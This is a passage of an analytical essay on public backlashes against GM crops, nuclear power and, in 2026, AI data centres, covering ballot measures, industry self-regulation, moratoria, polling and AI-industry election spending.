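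A lead can also shrink because voters often turn against ballot measures as they learn the details. McFadden and Lusk have better evidence that the advertisements mattered. In September 2012, they surveyed 1,003 Californians, 75% of whom intended to vote for labels. They then showed each person one of the two real television advertisements, chosen at random, and asked again.

Among the 503 who saw the opponents' advertisement, 95 switched from yes to no and 16 switched the other way, so support fell by almost 16 percentage points. Among the 500 who saw the supporters' advertisement, 38 switched to no and 36 to yes, so support barely changed. Both groups also answered a question about food prices in between, so that question can't explain the difference. The sample was young and well educated, and the researchers recorded voting intentions minutes after one viewing, so the effect on the real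 vote may have been quite different.

It is easier to make voters doubt a proposal than to make them like a product. In their advertisement, the measure's opponents complained about its loopholes, such as an exemption for prepared food, instead of defending GM food. Cincinnati's motorists had also won by attacking the speed governor rather than defending fast driving.

Asking about price reduced support for labels even more. McFadden and Lusk asked the 756 people who favoured labels whether they would still do so if food prices rose by a randomly chosen amount, which averaged 15%. Only 388 said yes. People can support labels in a poll without paying for them, and the opponents' campaign reminded them that they might have to pay more in a shop.

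Bovay and Alston (2016), in *GM Labeling Regulation by Plebiscite*, analysed California's vote on GM labels precinct by precinct and found that support for Democrats predicted it best. They projected that labels would have won a majority only in Hawaii, Rhode Island, Vermont and the District of Columbia. Their projection is based on a vote that followed a $45 million campaign, so it can't show how other states would have voted without one. Washington's voters rejected a similar measure in 2013, and Oregon's did in 2014 by 837 votes out of about 1.5 million. The seed and food companies also outspent the supporters in those states. AI companies have since begun spending heavily on American elections.

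### Vermont's label and the national law that replaced it

Vermont's legislature passed a labelling law for genetically modified food in 2014, so there was no referendum campaign for companies to outspend. Food manufacturers sued, but a federal judge refused to block the law. Because separate packaging for one small state is awkward, some large manufacturers, including General Mills, decided to label their products nationwide.

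The law took effect on 1 July 2016. Before the end of the month President Obama signed a federal act that pre-empted it. The act also required labels, but on terms that suited the industry much better:

- The Department of Agriculture took until December 2018 to write the standard, and labels became compulsory only in January 2022.
- The required word is "bioengineered", which few shoppers knew, rather than "genetically modified".
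- A company may use text, a symbol or a QR code that shoppers have to scan with a phone, as *Signaling impacts of GMO labeling on fruit and vegetable demand* explains.

The companies had delayed the rule by more than five years and weakened it, but it isn't clear that the stricter label would have hurt them. Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018) studied Vermont's brief experiment with mandatory labels and reported in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* that the labels made people less hostile.

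The study combined surveys from Vermont with surveys from the rest of the country, 7,871 responses in all, from three dates before the labels appeared and two after. Both surveys measured hostility on a scale from 1 to 5, with 5 the most hostile. Labels stayed on many Vermont packages for months after the law lapsed.

| Survey | Vermont | Rest of the country | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 | 0.55 |
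| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 | 0.44 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 | 0.85 |
| November 2016 (after labels) | 3.47 | 3.36 | 0.11 |
| March 2017 (after labels) | 3.72 | 3.19 | 0.53 |

The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in hostility elsewhere from the change in Vermont over the same period. It assumes that hostility in Vermont would otherwise have changed by the same amount as in the rest of the country. On average, hostility fell by 0.24 points in Vermont and rose by 0.04 elsewhere, so the simple estimate is a fall of 0.28 points.

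Kolodinsky and Lusk's headline result, a 19% reduction in opposition, comes from a model that lets Vermont and the rest of the country follow separate trends. Hostility in Vermont had been rising before the labels, and the model assumes that it would have kept rising without them. On that assumption, the estimated fall is 0.59 points. They divided this by 3.08, the level predicted with labels. Dividing by the level predicted without labels would give 16%. Both percentages measure the change in an average score, not the share of opponents who changed their minds.

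The two surveys also asked different questions. Vermonters said by telephone whether they supported or opposed GM ingredients, while other Americans said online how concerned they were about GM food as a health hazard. This difference matters if the two answers don't move together, and they may not. The gap between the two groups was also about the same in March 2017 as in March 2014, so the result depends heavily on unusually hostile answers in one survey in March 2016 and unusually mild answers in one that November.

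The figures are too unstable to prove that labels calm people, but they are evidence against the industry's fear that a plain label would work as a warning. According to Wallheimer, Lusk suggested that shoppers who saw the label on a brand they trusted decided the ingredients must be all right. European supermarkets had reacted very differently to labels in the 1990s, when campaigners were already attacking the stores and the stores could easily buy unmodified soya. Vermont's labels appeared after Americans had been eating GM food for twenty years, mostly without thinking about it.

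### Reactor owners inspect one another

Unlike online companies, which used self-regulation mostly to change what they published, the companies that ran American reactors used it to change how they worked. In 1979, within months of the Three Mile Island accident, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in Atlanta, after the presidential commission on the accident urged the industry to set and police its own standards. Joseph Rees called his history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) because the owners believed that another serious accident at any plant could close all of them.

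About every two years the institute sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. Some members are engineers on loan from other utilities, who know where to look for problems in a badly run plant. The team watches operators at work, compares what it sees with the institute's standards and grades the plant from 1 to 5. The institute keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the chief executives of all the utilities at a private annual meeting, where a poor grade is humiliating. A poor grade also raises the plant's premium with an insurer that the utilities own together.

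The institute can't fine a company or close a plant, and at first some utilities ignored it. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the NRC, the federal regulator, shut the plant in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute's president then told the utility's board that its senior managers were to blame, and the utility soon replaced them. Rees argues that peer pressure worked because the NRC backed it with powers the institute lacked.

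American nuclear plants did improve. They produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. Emergency shutdowns at a typical reactor fell from about seven a year in 1980 to less than one by 2000, and no American reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island.

It is uncertain how much of this the institute achieved, since the NRC was tightening its own rules over the same years and every American plant joined the institute, leaving none for comparison. The owners also had a growing financial reason to avoid shutdowns. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) found that safety did not worsen, and on some measures improved, at plants that states made utilities sell to companies competing in the electricity market. Peer inspection has missed serious faults. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid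 had eaten a hole in the reactor lid, leaving less than a centimetre of steel. Inspectors from both the NRC and the institute had overlooked the leak.

American chemical companies copied the idea after a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, but their code, Responsible Care, at first had no outside inspections or penalties for breaking it. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members had reduced their pollution more slowly than other chemical firms. Companies with poor environmental records had good reason to join, because membership improved their image without subjecting them to inspections.

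The reactor owners did not win back the public in the 1980s. By the end of the decade a large majority of Americans opposed new plants, and the institute was so secretive that few people could have known about its work. That work helped existing plants keep running, which was worth a great deal to their owners, but it didn't revive orders for new ones.

### Protest inside German drug companies

Sometimes a company believes it has resisted a movement when it has already given in. *From Streets to Suites*, by Weber, Rao and Thomas, examines this in West Germany, where the Greens, churches and women's groups campaigned against genetic engineering in the 1980s. Activists compared it to nuclear power and Nazi eugenics. The study follows six drug companies from 1980 to 1990, ending before the first federal law on the technology took effect so that the law could not explain its findings. It draws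 on 295 newspaper articles, nine hours of television footage, company reports, activists' newsletters and 18 interviews with participants.

The companies sent scientists to public debates, but the scientists did badly. One public relations manager thought he was winning an argument at a school until a woman in the audience asked whether he was "only a brain". None of the executives came to agree with the protesters. Shareholders rejected the activists' resolutions, workers saw the activists as a threat to jobs, and patients accepted genetically engineered drugs made abroad.

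The protests still weakened the executives and scientists who supported biotechnology inside the companies. Executives who promoted it risked looking besieged and distracted from the rest of the business. Some scientists did not tell their children what they worked on, because teachers would criticise them. Chemists whose skills the new methods threatened, and managers of other divisions competing for the same money, now had a respectable reason to object.

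Protest also changed companies' financial calculations because it could delay their products. One executive's rule of thumb was that launching a drug a year late cut its total return by 30%, while overspending on production by half cut it by 15%. Boehringer Mannheim got approval for a biotechnology plant within a few months in conservative Bavaria. Hoechst waited four years or more in Frankfurt, where activists were strong and the Greens briefly controlled the state's environment ministry.

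The next table shows the six companies, ordered by how many of their board members had a background in medicine, pharmacy or biochemistry.

| Company | Share of board, 1985–89 | Exposure to protest | What it did | Success in biotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASF | 8% | Medium | Put its main research centre near Boston | Lower |
| Bayer | 9% | High | Set up production in California | Lower |
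| Hoechst | 17% | High | Decided in 1988 to invest only abroad | Lower |
| Schering | 32% | High | Held back, then bought two American firms in 1990 | Higher |
| Boehringer Mannheim | 49% | Low | Expanded its plant in Bavaria | Higher |
| Boehringer Ingelheim | 65% | Low | Stayed at its existing sites | Higher |

The diversified companies could invest in chemicals instead of biotechnology. Hoechst's new chief executive made a very large purchase in ceramics soon after he took over in 1985, and the company's $37 million plant in Frankfurt sat idle. The two Boehringer companies had no such alternative. Their managers believed that a drug company without biotechnology had no future, so they compared biotechnology projects with each other and carried on.

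Moving abroad let companies avoid the protesters but created other problems. Bayer spread research, production and marketing across American units that had little experience working together. "They didn't foresee or anticipate all the consequences," Weber said in Kellogg Insight's *The Fall of German Biotech* (2011).

With only six companies, it is hard to tell whether protest or diversification did more harm. Both Boehringer companies were specialists and far from the centres of protest, while Bayer and Hoechst were diversified and close to them. Schering helps a little in separating the two effects, because it was based in Berlin, where activists were strong, and did well after it sold its chemical businesses, though partly by buying companies in the United States. Weber and his co-authors also checked whether the successful firms knew more, and found that patents and research alliances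 did not explain the difference.

### When boycotts win, and whether giving in helps

German patients could hardly stage a boycott, because doctors chose their drugs. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), the sociologist Brayden King studied boycotts of American companies that national newspapers had reported between 1990 and 2005. A minority of the boycotts won a concession. Heavy media coverage made a concession more likely, as did a recent fall in the company's sales or reputation.

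King thinks that boycotts work mostly by threatening a company's reputation, since few persuade enough people to stop buying. That fits the British supermarkets, which dropped GM ingredients although only a minority of customers had asked them to. King and Sarah Soule also found, in *Social Movements as Extra-Institutional Entrepreneurs* (2007), that share prices fell by roughly 0.4% to 1% around protests against American companies between 1962 and 1990.

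These studies leave out boycotts that no newspaper reported. Most of those presumably failed, so the true rate of success is lower than in King's data. Success may also be partly what brings media coverage, because journalists prefer to write about campaigns that seem to be making progress.

Managers often worry that one concession will invite the next demand, and some evidence supports them. Mary-Hunter McDonnell, King and Soule followed 300 large American companies from 1993 to 2009 in *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics* (2015). Companies that activists had targeted were more likely to take steps such as setting up a board committee on social responsibility or publishing a report on the subject. Those that did so then became more receptive to activists' later demands. Managers may have intended the committees to protect the company from criticism, but the people on them had a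 reason to take complaints seriously.

Monsanto's opponents also made further demands within days of its promise on sterile seed, and campaigners in Britain moved on to animal feed once supermarkets had removed GM products from their shelves. But they had wanted all of this from the start. Greenpeace opposed all GM crops, so a promise about one technology that was not yet on sale could not have satisfied it, and a refusal would not have ended its campaign.

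Timing also makes it hard to tell whether concessions lead to more demands. Monsanto gave way after its share price had fallen by a third, and the reactor owners reformed after an accident had frightened the country. Companies that concede are usually under more pressure than those that don't, so they would probably have faced more demands afterwards whatever they did. A fair comparison would need pairs of companies that faced the same campaign at the same strength, where only one gave in. The German drug companies come closest, but none of them offered the protesters anything. Hoechst and Bayer moved their investment instead, and by the early 1990s the activists had turned to GM food.

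## Do restrictions won by a backlash last?

A company can also wait for the public to lose interest, as Europe's seed makers have done for longer than most. In June 1999 five European governments announced that they would block new GM crops. The European Parliament passed the first law to loosen the rules 27 years later, on 17 June 2026. The law applies only to a newer kind of plant, and the crops that started the dispute are as restricted as before.

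### A law for gene-edited plants

The law covers two "new genomic techniques", or NGTs. Targeted mutagenesis changes a plant's own DNA at a chosen spot, often with a tool called CRISPR-Cas9. Cisgenesis gives a plant genetic material from another plant that breeders could have crossed with it. Older GM crops, such as Bt maize, usually carry genes from unrelated species.

In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants from new mutagenesis techniques fell under the 2001 GM directive. Approval under those rules could take more than ten years and cost up to €10 million, according to Food Online's *The European Parliament Approves The New Legislation On New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* (2026). The European Commission proposed separate rules in 2023. The resulting rules sort the plants into two categories, according to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques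 and their food and feed* (2026).

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which plants | Few and simple changes, of a kind that conventional breeding could have produced | More extensive changes, or any plant edited to tolerate a weedkiller or make a known insecticide |
| Risk assessment and authorisation | No, only a check that the plant qualifies | Yes, under the GM rules |
| Label on food | No | Yes |
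| Label on seed | Yes | Yes |
| Can a country ban planting? | No | Yes |
| Allowed in organic farming? | No | No |

Category 1 allows many genetic changes. *The deregulation of the GMO/NGT adopted in Strasbourg* (Meunier, 2026), a critical account, gives the limit as 40 for soya, 80 for maize and 120 for wheat. But at Parliament's insistence, the category excludes the two most common traits of GM crops, weedkiller tolerance and built-in insecticide. Monsanto's 1996 soya would still need full authorisation and a label.

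The European Commission (2026) says the law entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028. Until then, the old rules cover every edited plant. The 2001 directive will be 27 years old by the time a category 1 seed can go on sale without authorisation.

### A narrow majority of governments

Parliament passed the law by 431 votes to 201, with 29 abstentions, according to Rothamsted Research (2026), a British crop institute that welcomed the law. The earlier vote among member states, on 21 April, was much closer. Eighteen of the 27 voted in favour, and they represented 66.59% of the EU's population, according to Inf'OGM's *EU Council approves deregulation of GMOs/NGTs* (2026). The law needed 65%, so it would have failed if one supporting country with Sweden's population had changed sides.

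France, Denmark, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg, the five governments behind the 1999 halt, were all among the 18. Most of those that refused explained why in statements in the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Croatia wanted each country to keep the right to ban planting. Austria argued that skipping the risk assessment broke an international treaty on modified organisms, and that organic farmers would pay to avoid unlabelled plants. Slovakia objected mainly to the lack of labels.

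Hungary made the best technical point, that the categories depend on the type, extent and number of genetic changes rather than on what the plant can newly do. One small edit can matter more than fifty. Supporters can reply that conventional breeders also release varieties with many untested changes, and that the law excludes two traits by name, but the number of edits is still only a rough guide to risk.

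Patents divided people who otherwise did not object to the plants. Parliament first voted on the proposal in 2024, passing it by 336 to 238 while demanding labels on the food and a ban on patents. Governments removed both demands, a new Parliament was elected, and the looser text won more votes. Members tried to restore the demands in June 2026, but no amendment passed. Bosse (2026) explains in *EU Parliament rejects last-minute patent amendments and passes NGT Regulation* that an amendment at that stage needed a majority of all 720 members.

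GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports that Slovakia and German organic breeders have each challenged the new law, and that both cases were on the EU courts' register by 23 September. SAFE (2026), a consumer group that supports Slovakia, relies on the 2018 ruling that such plants are GMOs. That argument looks weak on its own, because the court was interpreting a directive that Parliament and governments can change. Slovakia will probably need to show that the new law breaches something they can't change, such as the precautionary principle in the EU treaties.

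Labels could also return in England, which lifted restrictions on gene-edited crops earlier. In June 2026 a judge let campaigners challenge the new rules because the minister had wrongly believed he had no power to require labels on the food.

### Why Europe gave way on these plants

In Parliament, Silvia Sardone of the right-wing Patriots group said that her colleagues "remain opposed" to GMOs and that the new plants were "entirely different". With that distinction, a member who had promised voters to keep GM food out could vote for the law without breaking the promise. Friends of the Earth was trying to counter the distinction by calling the plants "new GMOs".

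The food companies had also changed sides since 1999. FoodDrinkEurope, the manufacturers' association, signed a joint statement in favour, according to FoodIngredientsFirst's *NGT update*. Supermarkets will find it harder to refuse the product, because the law requires neither a label nor a method of detecting the edits for category 1 food.

Eurobarometer found in 2010 that 66% of Europeans were worried about GM organisms in food. In 2019 it asked people to choose their main concerns from a list, and 27% chose GM ingredients. Only 21% had heard of genome editing. The questions differ, so the 66% and 27% figures aren't directly comparable. GM food had probably become a less prominent concern before the law changed, but that doesn't mean people approved of it, and nobody yet knows how shoppers will react to the first edited food.

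### Nuclear bans, on paper and at the plant

Governments have reversed more restrictions on nuclear power, mostly since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Few of the reversals have produced a reactor.

| Place | Restriction | Change in law or policy | At the plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 2003 law: no new reactors, and old ones close after 40 years | Parliament repealed it in May 2025 | Two reactors run until 2035; five have closed since 2022 |
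| Italy | Referendums in 1987 and 2011 | Cabinet approved a bill in 2025 to prepare for new reactors | None has run since 1990 |
| Switzerland | 2017 referendum: no licences for new reactors | Government asked parliament in August 2025 to lift the ban | Existing reactors run on; no new one ordered |
| Denmark | 1985 decision to plan without nuclear power | Government announced a study of small reactors in 2025 | None |
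| Taiwan | Policy of having no reactors by 2025 | Parliament allowed longer licences in May 2025 | The last reactor closed days later |
| Sweden | 1980 referendum: phase-out by 2010 | Parliament allowed replacements in 2010 and lifted the cap on numbers from 2024 | Six of 12 reactors have closed; no building has begun |
| South Korea | 2017 policy: no new reactors | A new president dropped it in 2022 | Two reactors under construction |
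| California | 2016 agreement to close Diablo Canyon by 2025 | 2022 law postponed closure to 2029 and 2030 | Both reactors are running |
| Illinois | 1987 ban on new reactors | Small reactors allowed in 2023, all sizes in January 2026 | None ordered |

South Korea is the only place in the table where a reversal has led to construction. It had suspended work on the two reactors only five years earlier, and its builders were still busy elsewhere. In Belgium, two of the five closures came after parliament had repealed the phase-out, because nobody had prepared those reactors to run for longer. Keeping a working reactor open is far easier than getting a new one built, and the industry's clearest gains, in Belgium and California, have been reactors that stayed open.

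Several restrictions on nuclear power remain in place. Austria still bans it. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, has called his country's nuclear exit a serious mistake, but no government has tried to undo it, and in October 2025 demolition crews blew up the cooling towers at Gundremmingen in Bavaria. California kept its 1976 law against new reactors even when it saved the Diablo Canyon plant from closure, and Oregon and Minnesota still had their restrictions at the start of 2026. Wisconsin, Kentucky, Montana and West Virginia repealed theirs between 2016 and 2022, but none of those repeals has yet led to a working reactor.

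### What came before each reversal

In March 2022, within weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and with gas prices high, Belgium's government decided to extend the lives of two reactors. The energy minister who had to arrange the extension was a Green. Belgium repealed its phase-out law three years later, after a change of government. New governments also preceded the reversals in Sweden, South Korea and Italy. In Taiwan, opposition parties had won control of parliament, but the president's party still wanted to finish the phase-out.

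Gavin Newsom supported closing California's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant as lieutenant governor, but changed his own position as governor. Heat waves caused blackouts in August 2020, and the state was short of power that met its climate targets. By 2022 Newsom was asking the legislature to keep the plant open.

Illinois needed a product that looked different before it would relax its restrictions on nuclear power. In 2023 the governor, J. B. Pritzker, vetoed a bill that would have allowed many kinds of advanced reactor. A few months later he signed one limited to reactors of up to 300 megawatts, less than a third the size of a normal one. Two years after that, with data centres pushing up forecasts of demand, he signed a law that allowed large reactors as well. Denmark's government has drawn a similar line between small modern reactors and the conventional plants its parliament rejected in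 1985. It is unclear whether Europe's seed companies can follow the same path as Illinois and use category 1 to get the older GM crops accepted. Legislators excluded weedkiller tolerance from the category, which suggests they were thinking about that possibility.

Demand alone can revive a reactor that was not closed by a ban. The undamaged unit at Three Mile Island closed in 2019 because it was losing money. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy its electricity for 20 years to supply data centres, and the owner began preparing to restart the unit.

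Changes in the law did not always follow changes in public opinion. American support for nuclear power rose from 44% in 2016 to 61% in 2025 in Gallup's surveys, so Illinois followed a national shift. But Wisconsin repealed its restrictions in 2016, when support was at its lowest since Gallup first asked in 1994. Germans turned against the reactor closures in 2022, but the reactors closed anyway.

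Taiwan shows that votes don't always settle whether a restriction lasts. In 2018 its voters struck the 2025 deadline for ending nuclear power out of the electricity law, but the government kept to the deadline anyway. In August 2025 about 74% of those who voted wanted to restart the last nuclear plant if regulators judged it safe, but the referendum failed because the yes votes fell short of a quarter of the electorate.

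### What the delay cost

Some firms quit or were sold before they could benefit. Siemens, which had built Germany's reactors, left the nuclear business in 2011. BASF moved its plant biotechnology headquarters from Germany to North Carolina in 2012 and stopped developing GM crops for Europe. Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018 and dropped the name. An industry may be able to outlast a backlash, but its original companies, managers and engineers often can't.

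The lost farm income looks modest. Park, McFarlane and colleagues (2011), in *The impact of the EU regulatory constraint of transgenic crops on farm income*, estimated that European farmers would have earned between €443 million and €929 million more a year if they could have grown GM crops wherever it was profitable. The upper figure is about a quarter of one per cent of the value of EU farm output. The estimate excludes seed companies' losses and assumes that the crops would have found buyers, although European supermarkets would not have bought them in those years.

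Nuclear builders lost more of their market. The International Energy Agency (2025), in *The Path to a New Era for Nuclear Energy*, counted 52 reactors that had begun construction since 2017. Of these, 25 were Chinese designs and 23 were Russian, leaving four for the American, French and Korean firms that had once led the business.

The public is not to blame for all of that. France had no ban, yet it began no new reactor at home between 1991 and 2007 because it already had plenty. The next one, at Flamanville in Normandy, took 17 years to build and cost about four times the first estimate. In an official review in 2019, Jean-Martin Folz attributed part of the trouble to skills that the industry had lost in the gap. The two reactors completed in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 were seven years late and cost about $35 billion, more than double the plan. American utilities had stopped ordering reactors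 mainly because they lacked demand and money, so protest explains only some of the lost experience there.

### Did the delay prevent harm?

Opponents of GM crops say the halt was worthwhile. Their case is strongest for herbicide-tolerant crops. Charles Benbrook calculated in 2012 that these crops had added 239 million kilograms to American herbicide use since 1996, largely because weeds had evolved resistance and farmers sprayed more. Europe avoided that increase. His critics answer that weight is a poor measure, because the main herbicide is less toxic than many it replaced. Benbrook also found that Bt crops had cut insecticide use by 56 million kilograms, a benefit Europe mostly missed. The American record gives no sign that the halt protected anyone from illness caused by GM food, which was the original fear.

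Whether restrictions on nuclear power last depends on what replaces it. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha (2022) used hourly data from power plants to estimate what would have happened if the reactors that closed after Fukushima had kept running. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost power. They put the cost to society at €3–8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution, and thought the reduced risk of an accident could not plausibly be worth that much.

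That comparison covers reactors that were already working. A country that never built any avoided the expense as well as the risk, and a few of the plants that American utilities cancelled would have been half idle. But other sources had to supply the electricity people did need. In the early 1990s Denmark, which had given up nuclear power without building a plant, made about nine-tenths of its electricity from coal.

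## What has public hostility to AI produced so far?

The restrictions on nuclear power and GM crops have existed for decades, long enough to see which ones lasted. Most of those that followed the hostility to artificial intelligence (AI) in 2026 are less than a year old. Nearly all of them apply to data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models, and hardly any apply to the models, the software behind products such as ChatGPT.

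### What Americans think of AI, and how much they care

In March 2026 Gallup asked Americans for the first time whether they would favour an AI data centre in their area, using the wording of its long-running question about nuclear plants. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% opposed a data centre, including 48% who were strongly opposed, while 53% opposed a nuclear plant. Opposition to a local nuclear plant has never exceeded 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001. Majorities in both main parties opposed a data centre, though Democrats opposed it more strongly.

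One poll can't show a trend, but other pollsters have asked similar questions more than once. The table's figures on AI in general come from Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Its figures on data centres come from *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data*, in which Alberto, a newsletter writer, compiled polls up to May 2026.

| Opinion | Group | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
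| AI does more harm than good | All adults | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% |
| AI does more harm than good | Aged 18–29 | 30% (2023), 36% (2025) | 47% |
| Businesses will use AI responsibly | All adults | 31% (2025) | 27% |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | All adults | 73% (2025) | 79% |
| Support building data centres locally | Voters nationally | 51% (March 2025) | About 25% (April) |
| Comfortable with a data centre nearby | Virginia voters | 69% (2023) | 35% (April) |
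| Data centres cost more than they are worth | Wisconsin voters | 55% (October 2025) | 70% (February) |

The figures on data centres fit Alberto's conclusion that every available measure points to a collapse in public opinion, but the figures on AI do not. The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell after 2023, then rose back to roughly its earlier level. Only young adults are clearly more hostile than before. Opinion in the rest of the world seems milder. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* cites a Stanford figure that 59% of people surveyed globally in 2025 expected AI to do more good than harm, up from 55% a year earlier.

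Public hostility has not led to a boycott of AI, which people still use a great deal. Gallup reported in November 2026 that 53% of American employees used it at work at least a few times a year, and 16% every day. In another Gallup survey, of people aged 14 to 29, use held steady over a year while the share who felt angry about AI rose by nine points to 31%. Some people probably use it because their employer expects them to, so use does not necessarily mean approval.

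Polls give mixed evidence of how much voters care about AI data centres. In an NBC News poll in October 2026, only 3% of voters named them as the country's most important issue. Yet over half of those who voted in November told exit pollsters that data centres were a major factor, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Both results can be true because voters can call many issues major but name only one as the most important. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) adds that the most common answer in the NBC poll was the cost of living, and that this includes fear of higher electricity bills. The 3% figure therefore understates how much people care, and the exit poll probably overstates it.

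Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) argues that data centres have become a proxy for AI as a whole. People have little power over the AI products that companies release, but data centres need local permits. Gallup's April follow-up supports this only in part. Half of the opponents mentioned the resources data centres use, such as water and electricity, about a fifth mentioned local quality of life, and about a fifth mentioned higher bills or other costs. Only a minority mentioned AI itself, though residents who are worried about AI may still talk about water because a council can act on that complaint.

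### Pauses by states and towns

On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed an executive order that paused permits for new "hyperscale" data centres, the very large ones that cloud and AI companies use, for a year. It was the first statewide halt in the country, according to *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026). The order does not affect existing data centres. A moratorium bill had also reached Hochul's desk, but she had not signed it. Because the pause is an executive order, a governor could end it without the legislature's approval.

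Maine had come close to a longer pause. In April its legislature voted to halt large data centres until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill. According to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, Mills agreed that a moratorium would be "appropriate". She objected that the bill would have blocked one project with strong local support, on the site of a paper mill that closed in 2023. The closure had cost a town of fewer than 5,000 people hundreds of jobs and more than $1 million in tax revenue. Nobody spoke against the data centre when the local authorities considered it, and they approved it unanimously.

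Legislators in 15 states proposed a moratorium on data centres in 2026, but only the bills in Maine and New York reached a governor. South Dakota considered a statewide halt but passed a narrower law that stops the state from limiting local governments' power to regulate or ban data centres. This is the reverse of pre-emption, and it gives opponents a way to fight data centres locally that a state government friendlier to the industry can't easily take away.

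Cities and counties have imposed most of the restrictions. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that by August, most states had at least one local government that had moved to pause construction. Most of these pauses were meant to last only until officials had written standards for new projects. Even so, companies now have to lobby hundreds of local governments, each with its own rules.

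State legislatures have also become less willing to subsidise data centres. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, reviewed American bills on data centres for an environmental justice group that opposes many of them. About 32% of the bills he had reviewed by the summer of 2025 offered new or larger incentives to developers, compared with about 11% in the 2026 legislatures. By the end of July 2026, state legislatures had enacted 47 measures and Congress none. Sixteen of the 47 put new rules on data centres, nine cut existing incentives, and twelve ordered studies or data collection. Only two increased incentives, and both dated from April 2025.

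Bernard expects studies, modest regulation and smaller tax breaks to do little to slow construction. He is probably right about those measures, since a developer with enough money can pay a higher tax bill, but a refused permit is harder to overcome.

### How much building has the hostility stopped?

Local opposition, moratoria or lawsuits blocked or delayed $156 billion worth of American data center projects in 2025, according to the tracking group Data Center Watch. This is the most commonly cited figure, but Alberto warns that it measures disruption rather than cancellation, so a campus that opens six months late counts in full. Axios cites data from the research service Heatmap Pro showing a record number of cancellations in the first quarter of 2026 amid resistance from residents.

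Some of the projects were very large. Prince William County in Virginia had approved a $24.7 billion campus of 37 buildings on 2,100 acres beside the Manassas Civil War battlefield. Residents sued, and in April 2026 the county stopped defending the project in court. The developer gave it up two weeks later.

The city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted 7–0 in August 2025 against a data center campus linked to Amazon. The developer then got zoning from the surrounding county, which set off more protests. A count of blocked projects would include this one, although it may still be built a few miles away.

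As with the American reactors, nobody has worked out how many of these projects would have failed anyway. Developers often propose more sites than they need, and a company that has lost its financing or its power supply may prefer to blame the neighbours. Nobody has a reliable count of the projects that met no opposition, either. McAdam and Boudet found a real movement in only one of 20 communities facing a large energy project. Opposition to data centres is surely more common than that, but we can't tell how common from the famous fights.

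### Forty of forty-one ballot measures

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres. The side that wanted limits won 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), an analysis for the election reference site Ballotpedia. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal for extra reviews of large developments. Voters had also sided against data centres in all six local measures decided earlier in the year.

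| What the 40 votes did | Number |
|---|---|
| Banned data centres completely | 5 |
| Banned some, such as large ones | 12 |
| Paused them for six months (all in Maine) | 3 |
| Required zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Refused rezoning or other steps towards building | 6 |
| Stated an opinion with no legal force | 9 |

More than half of the 40 were in Ohio, which already has nearly 200 data centres. The places that voted were not typical, since in most of them someone had collected signatures or a council had felt enough pressure to hold a vote. Even so, 40 out of 41 is remarkable. Cincinnati voters rejected speed governors by a wide margin in 1923, but the devices would have restricted their own cars, whereas people who vote against a data centre can still use a chatbot that runs on computers in another state.

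### What the AI industry's campaign money bought

Most of the AI industry's election money went through two rival networks of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) lists the network's main donors as the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and the OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, who gave another $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards and is backed by Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

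AI groups spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. The $250 million total in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) also includes the cryptocurrency industry's spending, which was about twice that of the AI groups.

The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had helped write New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, possibly because of Leading the Future's advertisements. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

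The groups then pulled back. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. The largest bet on a close race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1% to 46.7%. Most Republicans either network had supported in close races also lost. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

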